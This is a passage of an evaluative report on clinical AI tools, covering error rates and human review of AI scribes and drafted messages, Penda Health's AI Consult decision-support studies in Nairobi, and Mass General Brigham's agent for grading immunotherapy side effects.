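Fox and colleagues also measured how much the reviewer's standard affects the count. On a fifth of the notes, the strict review flagged 27.8%. One of the same models flagged 96.5% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If errors were independent, that rate would put at least one hallucination in 36% of 30-sentence notes (an assumed length). *Evaluating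 the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* instead counted key clinical facts in simulated visits, and found that scribes omitted or garbled 26.3% of them. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates has to know how each vendor counted.

### What reaches the record in 10,000 visits

Multiplying the number of visits by the share of drafts with a serious error, and then by the share of those errors that clinicians miss, gives an estimate of how many signed notes contain one. At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, 10,000 visits would produce about 530 drafts with a serious error. The sample had only 19 such notes, so the true number of drafts could plausibly be anywhere from 340 to 820.

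The detection rate has to be an assumption, because none of these studies measured it in live practice. If clinicians catch one-third of the errors, as in the message simulation, they sign about 353 notes with a serious error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. If clinicians catch errors in scribe notes at that higher rate, they sign about 65 notes with a serious error.

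The true number probably lies between 65 and 353. A doctor who attended the visit should catch more errors than one reading a stranger's message. But a language model usually writes plausible sentences, so its errors are probably harder to spot than those of speech recognition, which often produces nonsense. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that overseeing doctors usually identify them, which gives some support to the more hopeful end of that range. However, the cardiologists' count may leave out hallucinations that they missed.

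Many of these errors will harm no one, because a pharmacist, a later doctor or the patient may notice them. If clinicians caught two-thirds of the errors in drafts instead of one-third, the number remaining after they sign would fall from 353 to 177, the same reduction as halving the errors in the drafts.

### Source links and forced edits

Linking each statement to its source saves the doctor a search, but may also make a wrong statement more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice included a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

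The study compared different questions, so part of the gap may reflect the questions. A link to a visit's transcript may also work differently from a citation for medical advice. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that links make reviewers more sceptical. Links also don't help reviewers catch omissions, because they can only be attached to text that is there.

*CARE* (2026) tested flags that point out content missing from a summary. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without the flags. The clinicians' own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 percentage points with the flags, but this difference could be due to chance. Their editing cut omissions by about 12 points with or without the flags. Three clinicians are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that flagging missing content doesn't ensure that clinicians add it.

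Software could also stop clinicians from approving a draft with one click. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, propose deliberate "friction" that increases with the risk of the decision, but they present it as an untested hypothesis. There appear to be no trials of forced edits in messages or notes. *Who Does What?* cites findings that measures meant to make people think can worsen automation bias, or cause alert fatigue, in which doctors dismiss warnings because they see so many. In the message simulation, several physicians edited each faulty draft without removing the error, and those edits would have satisfied a forced-edit rule.

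### A second model as checker

A hospital can have another model compare each note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for an error planted in one note. It measured how often a checker gave the faulty note the lower score, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss. Across eight checker designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. A checker can look up an invented allergy in the transcript, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for a real allergy that was left out.

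Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. However, *For the record* suggests that omissions are harder for people to catch too.

Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. If those rates held in a clinic where 18% of drafts omit something, as at UC Davis, then in 10,000 notes the checker would correctly flag about 660, wrongly flag about 510 and miss more than 1,100 with omissions. It would need recalibrating first, because thresholds set on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

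More specialised detectors may do better, and *OmitEHR* (2026) describes one that looks for omissions in hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a method that used a language model as judge. Both clinicians agreed on only 2.84 of the detector's suggestions per summary, so even experts disagree about what a summary must include. For now, using a second model is a reasonable way to catch invented content, but it is poor at catching omissions.

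### Sampling audits and workload limits

Auditing a sample of notes is the way for a hospital to learn its own error rate with the least effort. The UC Davis survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, though most physicians covered fewer than the 20 notes requested. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, advised hospitals to compare a varied sample of notes with what people said in the visit rather than wait for vendors' data, and to track accuracy separately for groups such as patients with accents.

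An audit can reveal drift if reviewers apply the same standard each time, but it corrects only the notes it samples. To find out whether prior review works, a hospital would also have to audit the signed notes and see which errors from the drafts remained. Taylor and colleagues suggest an easier measure, the share of notes that physicians leave unedited. A rise in that share could mean that physicians are becoming less vigilant or that the drafts are getting better.

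Careful review also uses up the time that these tools are supposed to save. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, or an hour and a half over a day of 20 visits. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted messages also add editing work. In New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that no one answered. Hospitals could stop producing those drafts with little loss. They could also cap the number of drafts per clinician or set aside time for review, but there seem to be no studies of whether either measure would help clinicians catch more errors.

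### The comparison with unaided clinicians

Doctors who write their own notes make mistakes too. If a model's draft is better than what the doctor would have written, weak review matters less.

Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These averages probably overstate the number of mistakes, because language models identified the discrepancies and a good short note leaves things out on purpose. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The physicians' rate is high enough that the study's definition of hallucination may be too broad.

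Clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes in a study led by the Veterans Health Administration. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of each of five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing which were which. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians scored higher on every aspect of quality, with the widest gap in a case of back pain, where they scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3. Some of the recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks, which may have put the software at a disadvantage. The clinicians were also writing for a study rather than between patients in a busy clinic.

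Results differ for other tasks. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated one-line AI summaries above physicians' own for accuracy and completeness. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared AI and physician versions of consent information for targeted drug therapies. Hallucinations appeared in 27.1% of the AI texts and none of the physicians' texts. Omissions appeared in 8.6% of the AI texts and 20.0% of the physicians', but that difference could be due to chance.

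A doctor used to spotting gaps in colleagues' notes may therefore be unprepared for a note that describes an examination nobody performed. Most of these comparisons also score AI text that no clinician has corrected, whereas a hospital is actually choosing between signed notes that began as AI drafts and notes that the same doctors write alone. To compare those fairly, it would have to check both against recordings.

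## A safety check on every visit: Penda Health in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a model to catch clinicians' mistakes, whereas scribes and drafted messages depend on a clinician to catch the model's. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the clinician fills it in and warns them if something looks wrong. It can't order tests or prescribe drugs, so it counts as advisory (A1). Penda built it with its record software supplier, using a model from OpenAI, which also paid for the first large study of the tool and helped analyse the results.

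Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added automatic reminders for some common conditions to its record software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, while other quality work was also under way. But reminders only help with conditions that someone has written a rule for, and clinical officers see patients with almost every kind of condition.

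### What triggers a check and what each colour requires

One of Penda's patients was a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. Five fields in the child's record triggered a check: the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Each time the clinical officer finished typing in one and moved on, the software sent the record so far to the model, without the child's name. The model also received standing instructions that described Penda's clinics, summarised the relevant guidelines and gave examples of problems that deserve each colour. It returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

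Green appears as a tick, and the clinician carries on. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue. In this case the officer had prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, although the stool test showed no parasites. The model returned a red flag with advice against using the drug, and the officer removed the prescription.

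The officer could also have acknowledged the flag and kept the prescription. Penda leaves the decision with the clinician partly because the model receives only what she has typed, while she can examine the patient. The flags are also sometimes wrong. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same version in which a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red flags. The panel judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

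Penda had to work out by trial and error when to interrupt clinicians. At first it planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In an early build, acknowledging one red flag triggered another check of the unfinished note, which could produce another red flag. Clinicians who didn't see a green tick waited in case a warning was coming. In deciding what counted as serious, Penda made missing vital signs a red flag but relaxed the standard for incomplete histories, because the model was flagging notes that were normal for a busy clinic.

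These thresholds are set only by the wording and examples in the model's instructions. Korom and colleagues see Penda's ability to switch models easily as an advantage. However, a new model might separate yellow from red differently, so Penda would have to retest the thresholds.

### The earlier version and its safety record

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. That result helped persuade Penda's leaders to try the automatic version on a large scale. The audit was in effect a release gate, though Korom and colleagues do not mention a pass mark.

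*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of Penda's audit finding none in 100 cases would have been about 3 in 10,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. Penda advertised for the physicians on 30 January 2025, the same day it switched on the automatic version of the tool for half its clinicians, so it based that expansion on the smaller, more favourable audit.

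Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful recommendations but on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Although this pattern resembles automation bias, clinicians may just have been keeping to their own plans. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a problem already in the clinician's notes, such as a wrong treatment. Clinicians could therefore "follow" the harmful advice by leaving their plans unchanged, which is also what they did when they ignored good advice.

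Some of the model's errors came from a lack of local context. It read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The first version's instructions included no Kenyan guidelines, and Penda added them in the second.

### The 2025 study

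From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. For the officers without it, the software ran the same checks in "shadow mode", storing the results without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

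The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits for physicians to rate. OpenAI selected the 108 raters, 29 of them from Kenya. The raters saw each record without knowing which group it came from or that the study concerned AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

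| Area | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative fall | Errors avoided per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 88 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 55 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 72 |

The last column is calculated from Korom and colleagues' estimate of the tool's effect across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. They expect 28,880 fewer treatment errors a year, or 72 per 1,000 visits. Dividing that fall of 7.2 percentage points by the relative fall of 12.7% gives a treatment error rate of about 57% without the tool. Allowing for chance, the tool could plausibly prevent about 25 to 85 diagnostic errors and 40 to 105 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The fall in errors involving tests is doubtful because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers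 adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics.

The error rate is above one half under a broad definition, which includes drugs that might do minor, unnecessary harm and any antibiotic given without a documented reason. The tool had its clearest effects on common errors. Inappropriate medication fell from 59.4% of visits to 52.3%, and missing advice or follow-up plans fell from 62.6% to 55.4%. Wrong doses (13.7% and 14.1%) and failures to escalate a patient who needed it (11.1% and 10.7%) hardly changed, though they are among the errors most likely to hurt someone quickly.

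The raters also judged care only from the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. This probably explains part of the improvement in histories, but it explains less of the improvement in treatment, because deleting an antibiotic from the record changes which drugs the patient takes home.

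Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They didn't know which group each visit belonged to, so their disagreement is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, but a stricter or more lenient panel would have found different absolute error rates. Two of OpenAI's own models also rated the visits, and their ratings generally showed larger benefits. By GPT-4.1's ratings, the relative fall in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rate notes more favorably if they were written to satisfy another model.

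Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients seek help elsewhere is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they were content to have been given something. Visits also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

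Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinician had the tool. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger. In three of the seven, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. These reports are voluntary, so they can't show that harmful advice was rare.

Two of the reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have the tool, and the silent check produced several red flags that nobody saw at the time. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have it. The model recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red flags did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them. Penda therefore can't tell whether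 the clinician saw the warning. Investigating such a case requires an audit log that records what reached the screen as well as what the model produced.

### Visits left in red

During the first month, clinicians with the tool took little notice of it. Penda could tell from its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, a new check runs and normally comes back yellow or green. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the flags.

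Penda's managers reviewed the ignored flags, thought most of them were sound, and tried to change the clinicians' habits. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others every week, and training sessions went through real cases in which a red flag had improved care. Managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. They also publicly recognised those who did well. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, and coaches persuaded them to type during the visit, when a warning could still help.

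The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The benefits also grew much larger over this period, although the model stayed the same. In the first month, the relative fall was only 6.4% for diagnostic errors and 4.3% for treatment errors, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the later improvement. That is plausible, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted the flags during the first month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of these changes.

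Clinicians also seemed to learn from the flags. The share of visits in which any first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. However, the 10% of clinicians who left the most flags unresolved improved for a while and then got worse again.

The left-in-red rate is an easy way to measure supervision and covers every visit, whereas the hospital in Brussels relied on ratings that few doctors gave. However, the rate measures agreement with the model. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. Red flags therefore do pick out worse care, but a green tick does not mean the treatment is free of errors. For tests, the colour was no useful guide, as physicians found errors in about 30% of visits whichever colour came last.

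Ranking clinicians by this rate is also risky. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. They may have practised excellent medicine, deferred to bad flags, or learned which phrases turn a red flag yellow. To tell these apart, someone would have to review a sample of the flags that clinicians resolved as well as the ones they ignored.

### The randomized trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Researchers who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms,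 unplanned referral to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, and another contributed 90 and 585, respectively.

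The tool's effect plausibly ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in them would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

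This is consistent with the earlier finding of 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. A child with a cold will usually recover with or without a needless antibiotic, so most of those errors would not be counted as treatment failures. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart murmur without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery.

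The evidence on the quality of care is mixed. Reviewers compared 2,000 records and rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when the clinician had the tool. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may have been grading some of the model's own text. The researchers found no improvement in particular decisions, such as antibiotics for fever, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, excluding staff and engineering.

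The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 red flags that the panel reviewed, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so it must have faulted many who followed the advice only in part. The left-in-red rate counts visits instead of flags, so the two studies can't be compared directly on this point. Still, stronger encouragement to use the tool might have produced a larger effect. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably spent the previous eleven weeks using the tool and learning from it, which may also have obscured the tool's effect.

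### Who ran the studies and where the results apply

OpenAI supplied the model for the first study, funded the research, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees are co-authors, and most of the other co-authors work for Penda. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group they were rating protect well against bias in the headline figures. The team also published its analysis code, though not the patient data. OpenAI's stake in the results probably affects which findings are emphasised more than it affects the figures themselves. Its own account of the partnership features the relative falls of 16% and 13%, which don't measure whether patients recovered.

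The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The publicity still favoured the good news. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts a secondary result in its headline and the main result further down. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the product was outside its remit, but the researchers reported every serious adverse event to the ethics committees and to an independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial.

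How well the results would apply to another health system depends on what that system has in place. The model's medical knowledge is probably fairly useful elsewhere. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a test on written cases in Rwanda, in which models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points above local clinicians on a five-point scale and lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. A better model should raise fewer false alarms, but Penda's clinicians were already ignoring a lot of good advice.

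Penda's clinics are harder to copy. They have laboratories and pharmacies on site, reliable digital records, regular audits and managers who could read the log of some 8,000 checks a day. A rural public clinic might have more errors to prevent but lack the test or drug that the model recommends. Experienced doctors might make fewer errors and be less willing to put up with pop-ups. A health system that buys similar software without paying for the coaching would probably get results closer to those of Penda's first month than to the published averages.

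## Grading cancer-drug side effects: the Mass General Brigham agent

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, has built an agent that reads clinical notes the morning after they are written and looks for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors. These cancer drugs release a brake on the immune system so that it attacks tumours, but it may then attack healthy organs as well. Up to 40% of patients have such side effects, which range from a rash to fatal inflammation of the heart. Doctors mostly describe them in free text, and billing codes identify only about 68% of the cases that lead to a hospital stay, so researchers have to read the charts.

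The team that built the agent has written two papers about it. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of deploying it, and *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the test results. Public agencies and charities funded the field guide, but the builders still had an interest in a good result. The agent now finds patients to register in a research biobank, and the team is considering it for triage in a service that treats these side effects. The field guide's closing discussion describes a larger role, crediting the agent with early alerts that enable intervention.

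### From yesterday's notes to a signed grade

The hospital first copies notes from Epic into a research database. At 5 a.m., a program picks out new notes on patients who have received a checkpoint inhibitor in the past 12 months. The program runs under its own account, and the hospital can audit its queries against the hospital's ethics and security rules. The notes then go to an OpenAI model over a private connection. The database runs 24 to 36 hours behind the live record. That delay is short enough for the biobank, which must register patients within 96 hours, but it could be too long for a patient with an inflamed heart.

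The agent then handles six conditions separately: inflammation of the lungs, liver, bowel, heart, thyroid and skin. For each one, the model decides whether the note describes a current or past episode. It makes this decision three times, and another call to the model, the "judge", settles any disagreement. The model also copies word for word the passages that support its decision, so the software can highlight them in the original note for a reviewer to check.

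Next, the agent proposes a severity grade with a short reason, again using three runs and a judge. It also records whether the doctor blamed the cancer drug and how certain the doctor seemed. Both labels are meant to capture the doctor's documented opinion, so if the doctor blamed the wrong drug, a correct label will repeat the mistake.

Finally, a reviewer, usually a research coordinator, accepts or changes the answers the agent has already filled in on a form. The system is designed to record every step in an audit log. The automated part takes less than 30 minutes each morning.

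### One patient on the grading scale

Cancer researchers grade side effects with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a scale from the US National Cancer Institute. The agent uses version 5.0. The general meanings of the grades below follow *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), and the last column gives the version 5.0 criteria for diarrhoea, a main symptom of an inflamed bowel (colitis).

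| Grade | General meaning | Diarrhoea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with no treatment needed | Fewer than 4 extra stools a day |
| 2 | Moderate: needs limited treatment, or interferes with tasks such as shopping | 4 to 6 extra stools a day |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening: needs hospital care, or interferes with self-care such as washing | 7 or more extra stools a day, or a need for hospital care |
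| 4 | Life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| 5 | Death | Death |

Suppose a man with melanoma normally has one bowel movement a day. Seven weeks into treatment, his oncologist writes that he has had six loose stools a day since the weekend and that the drug has probably caused colitis. The agent identifies a current episode, copies out the phrase about six stools, subtracts the usual one to get five extra, and proposes grade 2. It also records that the doctor considers the drug the "probable" cause. On Thursday a nurse writes that he is up to eight a day, which is seven extra, so the agent proposes grade 3.

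Nobody could have graded the first note from the stool count if the oncologist had left out the patient's usual number. Six stools a day would be grade 1 for a man who normally has three. Gallifant and colleagues cite missing stool counts and hospital stays as reasons why the middle grades are difficult. Thyroid hormone tablets for an underactive thyroid indicate grade 2, but if the patient is also in hospital, the agent has to work out whether the thyroid problem caused or prolonged the stay, which would make it grade 3. These distinctions matter because trials use the grades to decide when to change a patient's dose.

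### Two sets of results

The team first tested the agent on 263 older notes that experts had labelled. Its F1 score was 0.92 for current side effects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. The score fell to 0.66 for the exact grade, and to 0.51 for colitis. Most of the mistakes involved grades 2 and 3.

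Even these grading scores are inflated, because the team averaged the scores for all the grades and counted any grade with no examples as a perfect 1.0. If none of the notes described a fatal (grade 5) case of colitis, for instance, the 1.0 for that grade would have raised the colitis average. Detecting side effects was easier than grading them. A search for 779 keywords and phrases detected them as well as some of the language models did, though it couldn't supply grades or reasons. The repeated runs improved detection. A single run scored only 0.78, at about half the cost.

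From May to July 2025 the agent ran silently on 884 new notes, processing them as they arrived without showing clinicians the results. The score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones, and the agent's grades fully matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to new note templates, a wider range of patients and different ways of writing. One research assistant, working alone, supplied most of the human labels, so some disagreements may be that person's errors.

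The field guide reports better results. Unlike the hospitals in Brussels and Stanford, the team set and published pass marks that the agent had to meet before release. It needed an F1 score of at least 0.75 for detection, a precision of at least 0.80, a typical delay of less than two days, and an override rate (the share of labels that a reviewer disagrees with) below 10%. Gallifant and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.91, a precision of 0.92, a delay of 24 hours and an override rate of 2% over 12 weeks. This appears to be the same three-month period as the silent run, for which the later paper gives an overall score of 0.76, just above the pass mark, and a score below it for current side effects. The later paper's overall score also covers the labels for cause and certainty, which may explain part of the gap, but neither paper reconciles the two sets of results. A pass mark is of limited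 use unless the team also decides in advance how to calculate the score.

The 2% override rate is compatible with the worse results. Every note receives 36 labels, because the agent assesses the grade, cause and certainty of six conditions, both now and in the past. Most of those labels record that the patient doesn't have the condition. In the silent run, the agent and the reviewer disagreed about a grade in 335 notes (more than a third), about the cause in 113 and about certainty in 152. If each disagreement involved a single label, they disagreed on 600 of 31,824 labels, or 1.9%, which is close to the override rate.

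A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the side effects are. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, cites another detector that found about 95% of immune side effects and correctly cleared about 94% of hospital encounters without one, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that roughly one encounter in 90 involved a side effect, so false alarms from the other 89 outnumbered the real cases. The review recommends treating such flags as prompts for a person to check, never as final labels.

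### Whether reviewers correct the agent

In a randomized trial, 16 research coordinators and a research nurse graded 20 notes, some by hand and some with the agent's suggestions. The typical time per note was 4.0 minutes with the agent and 7.1 minutes without it. Reviewers got all six current grades right in 25.9% of notes with the agent and 19.4% without it. About three-quarters of the notes graded with the agent therefore still had at least one wrong grade after human review.

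Reviewers agreed with one another far more when they had the agent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on current grades rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. But the share of grades they got right rose only from 80.0% to 84.3%, which could be due to chance. They were most likely accepting the same suggestions, including some of the same wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the trial couldn't show whether the higher agreement came from better consistency or from complacency.

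The main results don't include the share of the agent's wrong grades that reviewers corrected, which would be the most useful figure. The trial also used notes from the older collection, on which the agent performed best. The agent makes more mistakes on new notes, so reviewers would have to catch more.

A separate system for skin side effects had a more encouraging result, with clear gains in both accuracy and agreement between reviewers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), assistance raised reviewers' F1 score from 0.77 to 0.88 and their agreement from 0.50 to 0.82, and roughly halved their time. The narrower task may explain the better result.

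### Where the effort went

For the field guide, Gallifant, who helped build the agent, and Kellogg, a researcher at MIT, interviewed 21 people who had worked on the project or on the hospital systems behind it. Eight were technical staff, eight were operational staff and five were clinicians, with an average of 18 years' experience. The video interviews took place between June and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Gallifant and Kellogg asked about the main steps, the lessons, and how the work differed from older kinds of machine learning. They grouped the answers into five "heavy lifts": data integration, validation, economic value, drift and governance. All the interviewees were insiders, and some may have been reluctant to criticize the project to one of its developers.

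The best-known finding is that developing the model and writing instructions took less than 20% of the effort, while implementation took more than 80%. Gallifant and colleagues don't describe any time records behind these figures or divide the 80% among the five burdens, so the split is best read as an informed estimate. It also depends on what counts as model work. The field guide classes the team's roughly six months of labelling notes to test the agent against as validation, but many researchers would call it part of developing the model.

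The team had planned to analyse notes as they were written, but found that a daily batch was enough and much easier to build. The hospital's database stored notes in two-line pieces without their formatting, which affected how they looked to reviewers. Security approvals could take months, and changes in vendors' tools forced the team to rework the software every few months. During validation, the agent sometimes attributed a problem to immunotherapy when the note didn't mention immunotherapy, so staff had to read notes themselves as well as calculate scores.

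Running the model on all 884 notes cost about $18.50. The field guide estimates that even a basic setup for clinical language-model tools costs $600,000 to $1 million a year, mostly for three to five staff, so running the model would be a very small part of what a hospital needs to budget.

The team drew up a table that lists, for each governance decision, who does the work and who is accountable for the result. For example, clinical informatics staff work out the acceptable error rates, and the hospital's AI governance board is accountable for them. The chief medical information officer is accountable for the response to incidents. The table settles accountability inside the hospital in advance, but it gives no role to OpenAI, even though a change to OpenAI's model could affect every grade.

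### Drift, new models and a new grading scale

Gallifant and colleagues propose a different check for each kind of change:

| What might change | Check | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| The notes, for example because the hospital treats different patients | Compare the wording, length and type of new notes with earlier ones every week | Alarm if any measure moves by two standard deviations for two weeks |
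| The model's behaviour, with no announced update | Rerun a fixed set of labelled notes every week, and have a person check a rolling sample of 20 notes every day | Alarm if F1 falls by 5%, or disagreement with the reviewer rises by 10 percentage points |
| The note format, for example because doctors start using AI scribes | Convert the labelled notes to the new format and test the agent on them every quarter | F1 must stay within 3 points of its earlier level |
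| The model itself, when the vendor releases a new one | Stay on a fixed version, rerun the labelled notes on the new one, and compare both on 5% of live notes | All main measures must stay within 3 points, with no increase in hallucinations or unsafe content |

The team was still putting these checks in place when it wrote the field guide, and had not evaluated them. The silent run suggests that the checks on new notes matter most. The agent's scores fell in that run because the notes were different, although the system had not changed. Rerunning the fixed set of older notes every week would therefore have shown no problem. The check on wording might have given a warning, but only a person labelling new notes could have measured the fall.

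A sample of 20 notes is too small for that. If reviewers normally disagree with one or more of the agent's grades in 38% of notes, as in the silent run, chance alone would set off the alarm on about one day in five, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Pooling several weeks of notes would make the alarm more reliable but slower.

Staying on a fixed version prevents a vendor from changing the model without warning, but only until the vendor withdraws that version. The comparison on live notes is then the more realistic test, but someone must label those notes to determine which model is right when the two disagree.

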